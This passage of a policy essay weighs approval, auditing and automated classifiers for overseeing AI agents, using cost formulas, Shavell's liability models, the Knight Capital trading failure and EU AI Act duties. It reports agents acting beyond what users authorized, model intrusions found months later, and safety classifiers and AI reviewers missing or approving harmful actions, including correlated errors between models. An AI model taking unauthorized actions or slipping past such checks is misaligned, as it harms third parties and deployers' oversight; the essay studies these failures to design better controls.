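Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) similarly found, in *Overeager Coding Agents*, that removing the statement of what the user had authorized raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behavior from zero to 17.1% on matched tasks. Clear limits can therefore reduce both the number of harmful actions an agent attempts and the share that a check misses.

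This is encouraging for firms whose work follows written rules, such as paying approved suppliers from known accounts. It will help less when users can't foresee what the agent might do. Yang and colleagues wrote their limits from the answer key, so the limits covered everything that mattered, but a real user may forget something.

A check may also weigh a limit against other considerations. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. If a firm wants a limit to hold regardless of the stakes, it should set a fixed rule that the AI reviewer can't override, which Claude Code allows.

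### How reliable is the 17% figure?

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. At a 30% miss rate and a $1,000 loss, the automated check would cost about 31 cents per payment, still well below the cost of the audit. A more serious problem is that the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. They exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

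The figure at least reflects some errors that the agent and the classifier share, because both are Claude models and Anthropic tested the classifier on actions that Claude had attempted. Tests with invented cases may not reveal these shared errors. The miss rate could also change when a firm replaces the agent's model, even if the check stays the same.

Shared errors matter again if another AI model does the later audit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

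p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)]·√[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal judgments, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for the same family), because that share also depends on each model's own accuracy. With another method, the share was slightly higher for different families.

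In the invoice example, the check misses 17% of harmful payments and the audit misses 30%. If their errors were independent, 5.1% of harmful payments would escape both. With the correlations above, 9.6% would escape if the models came from different families, and 11.3% if they came from the same one. The loss at which the audit becomes worth adding would rise from about $4,500 to about $7,100 for different families and $9,100 for the same family. These figures are rough, because models may share errors more or less often when judging payments than when judging factual claims.

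### Setting up the check and relying on it

Someone has to set up an automated check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier by default trusts only the current working folder and its linked online copies. It blocks some routine work on a company's other systems until someone lists those systems as trusted.

Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours on this at $100 an hour. At a $1,000 loss, the automated check saves 84 cents per payment compared with auditing, so the firm would recover the $2,000 after about 2,400 payments. A busy agent could make that many in a day, but a small firm might need years. Somebody also has to update the rules when the firm's systems change.

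Writing rules carefully can be worth the effort. In Beno's tests, adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised the share of hazards one model detected from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno sells approval software, and AI models wrote and labeled the test cases, so a firm should test its rules on its own agents' actions before relying on these rates.

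An effective check may also encourage people to take more risks. Anthropic says its classifier is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approved every action. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If a firm with no checks added one that missed 17% of harmful actions, then gave its agents six times as many opportunities to cause harm, its total losses would stay about the same.

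Some users keep certain decisions for themselves. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured the check not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto still verifies each action on live systems by hand. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. People may read requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. In OpenAI's example, the user had to make three decisions instead of 720.

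## What if someone other than the deployer bears the loss?

In the invoice example, the firm loses its own money when a harmful payment goes out, so it has reason to look for the cheapest mix of controls. But an AI agent can also harm customers, suppliers and people who have never dealt with the firm. If they bear part of the loss, the mix that is cheapest for the firm may cost far more once their losses are included.

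### A firm that bears a quarter of the loss

Suppose the firm bears a share w of each loss and other people bear the rest. The firm still pays for the checks, the false positives and the repair work, but it counts only w·L where the earlier formulas had L. Its break-even loss therefore rises from L* to:

L* / w

With the values in the invoice example, L* is about $9,500. A firm that bears a quarter of each loss will prefer auditing to approval until a harmful payment costs about $38,000. Between those two figures, blocking is cheaper overall but detecting is cheaper for the firm. If a harmful payment costs $20,000, the costs per payment are:

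| Control | Cost to the firm | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in advance | $5.50 | $1.50 | $7.00 |
| Audit afterward | $3.34 | $8.70 | $12.04 |

At 10,000 payments a year, choosing the audit saves the firm about $21,600 and costs other people $72,000.

Cheap automated checks make this conflict less serious. The check in the earlier example is worth its cost once a harmful payment would lose about $17 in total, or about $67 if the firm bears only a quarter of the loss. Even a firm that counts only its own losses would therefore install it for almost any payment that matters. The conflict returns with more expensive controls. If the firm audits payments either way, replacing the automated check with a careful manager's approval benefits everyone together when the total loss would exceed about $120,000, but it benefits the firm only when that loss would exceed about $480,000.

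### When rules work better than lawsuits

Lawsuits could remove the conflict by making the firm pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why they often don't. In this model, published in a journal in 1984, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm h, so the best choice for everyone together minimizes x + p(x)·h. But the firm pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability t, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes:

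x + p(x)·t·min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Suppose a firm has $10 million and a 50% chance of being sued for any harm it causes. If it causes $5 million of harm, it expects to pay half of that. If it causes $20 million, it expects to pay a quarter, and if it causes $100 million, only 5%. Courts could double the damages to offset the 50% chance of a lawsuit, but the firm still couldn't pay more than $10 million. Lawsuits against ambulance companies did little because the companies weren't always sued and couldn't always pay the full damages when they were.

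A regulator could instead require a certain level of care in advance. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

The invoice example shows how to compare the two approaches. Suppose a harmful payment costs $2,000 at half of all firms and $40,000 at the other half. The total cost per payment, including what other people lose, would be:

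| Policy | $2,000 firms | $40,000 firms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm approves payments | $5.20 | $9.00 | $7.10 |
| Every firm audits payments | $1.60 | $23.64 | $12.62 |
| Only the $40,000 firms approve | $1.60 | $9.00 | $5.30 |

The last policy is the cheapest, but the regulator can't impose it without knowing which firms are which. The firms do know, so lawsuits would lead them to choose it if they expected to pay at least 24% of the loss. If they expected to pay less, the $40,000 firms would switch to auditing, and the regulator would do better to make every firm approve its payments.

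Shavell finds that combining rules and lawsuits is often best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. For AI agents, a law might require an inexpensive automated check from every deployer and leave those whose agents could do more harm to add human approval. But if firms are very unlikely to pay for the harm they cause, lawsuits add nothing, and the rule has to be as strict as it would be without them.

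### Customers, suppliers and strangers

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability or regulation is better depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to administer. He concludes that society has broadly chosen sensibly, leaving typical accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly restricting activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

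A deployer usually knows more than a regulator about its own work, such as which payments are large and which customers are vulnerable, but it may know less about the AI model it has bought. If the same model fails in the same way at hundreds of firms, a regulator that collects incident reports could notice the pattern first. Shavell extends his analysis to firms that underestimate a danger the regulator understands. The threat of a lawsuit then does even less to make them take care, which strengthens the argument for a rule.

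Agents may also let small firms do more harm than they can pay for. The five-person landscaping firm could once harm only the people it worked for. If it gives an agent access to email and the web, the agent could send a fraudulent link to 100,000 people, and the firm couldn't compensate them all.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on who suffers the loss. A supplier owed $80,000 and a customer refunded $40 too little both know whom to blame, but only the supplier has enough at stake to sue. The customer can take her business elsewhere, which gives the firm some reason to be careful. A stranger has no business to take elsewhere and may never learn of the harm, as the intrusions during Anthropic's tests showed.

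Lawsuits are cheap to administer when harm is rare because courts act only after somebody complains. A rule, by contrast, imposes costs on every firm. Automated checks reduce this advantage of lawsuits because firms may pay only pennies per action to follow a rule that requires them. The regulator would still have to find out whether each firm's check works.

In 1977, the economist Donald Wittman described a related choice between monitoring inputs, such as how fast people drive, and monitoring outcomes, such as the crashes they cause. For an agent, the inputs include its permissions and the checks on its actions, while the outcomes include wrong payments and leaked records. An inspector can examine inputs even if no victim has come forward. But this helps only if the inputs predict the harm well, and a firm can have many controls but none that would stop its next mistake.

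### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, had such a list. The firm accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

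On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a new program for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for its router, the software that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Then, in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the installation.

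When the market opened, orders using the old setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept trading. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

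Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

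The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. A trader who paid too much that morning might not have known that Knight's software was the reason.

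### Why the rule didn't prevent it

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, partly to protect other people in the market. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to keep mistaken orders, and orders that exceed preset financial limits, from reaching the market. It had applied to Knight since 2011.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on what the router sent out. Its main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after the trades had happened. The tool didn't display limits or send automatic alerts, so somebody had to watch the screen and remember the limits. Its figures also fell behind when trading was heavy.

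The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace that morning, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much.

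Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. He didn't notice a drafting error that made it state only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

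Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider the larger risk that its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Partial liability doesn't explain Knight's failure very well, because Knight bore an enormous loss itself. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure, and a firm that understood the danger would have paid for that check even without a rule. Knight seems to have underestimated the risk, and the rule didn't correct this because Knight assessed its own compliance.

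The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the loss. The fine was less than 3% of Knight's loss. It was the agency's first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule required preventive controls, but in this case the SEC enforced it only after the loss. A regulator that wants prevention has to test the controls before an accident, for example by sending a deliberately faulty order through a copy of the system to see whether anything stops it.

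### What current rules require of deployers

The Market Access Rule covers the risks of a broker's automated systems, though it isn't specific to AI. A broker that let an AI agent send orders would therefore need automatic limits that could block them, and regular reviews of whether those limits work. The rule requires both blocking and monitoring, but it doesn't require a person to approve each order, which would have been impossible at Knight's pace of roughly 1,500 trades a second.

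The European Union's AI Act relies more on monitoring. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the amended law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them safely. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

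A stop button can prevent later harm if somebody is watching, but it doesn't make the agent wait for approval before acting. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

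The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they operate and keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must report this and suspend use. These are detective and corrective controls. Six months may be too short for some errors. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its models' intrusions, and a firm that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the records of it.

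None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

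Many business agents will never fall under these duties. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can't count as high-risk on the basis of the list of uses unless its intended purpose matches one of them. An agent that only pays invoices probably wouldn't be covered. The guidelines also treat complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a firm probably couldn't avoid the law by splitting a hiring system into several small agents.

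How the law applies to agents is unsettled, and the European Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions. This is a better starting point than Knight's inventory of controls because it can reveal an action that no control covers.

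The same regulation requires prevention more directly for one kind of harm to strangers. It adds a ban on AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct it where necessary. The ban is set to apply from 2 December 2026. Shavell's factors support this approach, because the victim may be unable to find the person who made the image, and money can't undo its circulation.

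Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends both kinds of control, advising firms to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, decide which important steps need a person's approval, and monitor the agent once it is working.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

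A law could go further and require a person to approve everything an agent does. Such a law would be simple to write, and an inspector could easily check for signatures. But it would impose the same burden on an agent that renames files as on one that transfers money, which is the problem with uniform standards in Shavell's model.

Requiring managers to approve payments could also increase the harm. If they approved harmful payments as readily as people approved the planted commands in Anthropic's test, and the firm gave up its audit to pay for the approvals, the total cost at the $40,000 firms would be about $39.60 per payment, compared with $23.64 for auditing alone. Each bad payment would also have a signature, giving the firm a record of compliance much like the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed.

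Prior authorization worked well for ambulance rides, but Eliason and colleagues cite other health care studies in which administrative requirements led doctors to stop accepting patients, or imposed large billing costs on doctors without reducing spending. Similarly, if approving an agent's actions takes longer than doing the work, some firms will give up useful agents, and some employees will use agents that their employer doesn't know about.

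Requiring approval is most justified for a few actions that are hard to undo and mainly endanger people outside the deployer's organization, such as publishing personal records or changing a patient's medication. The deployer has the least incentive to prevent these harms, and reviewers would see few enough requests to read them properly. For other actions, the law could require deployers to set limits enforced by software and to show how many planted errors their controls stopped.
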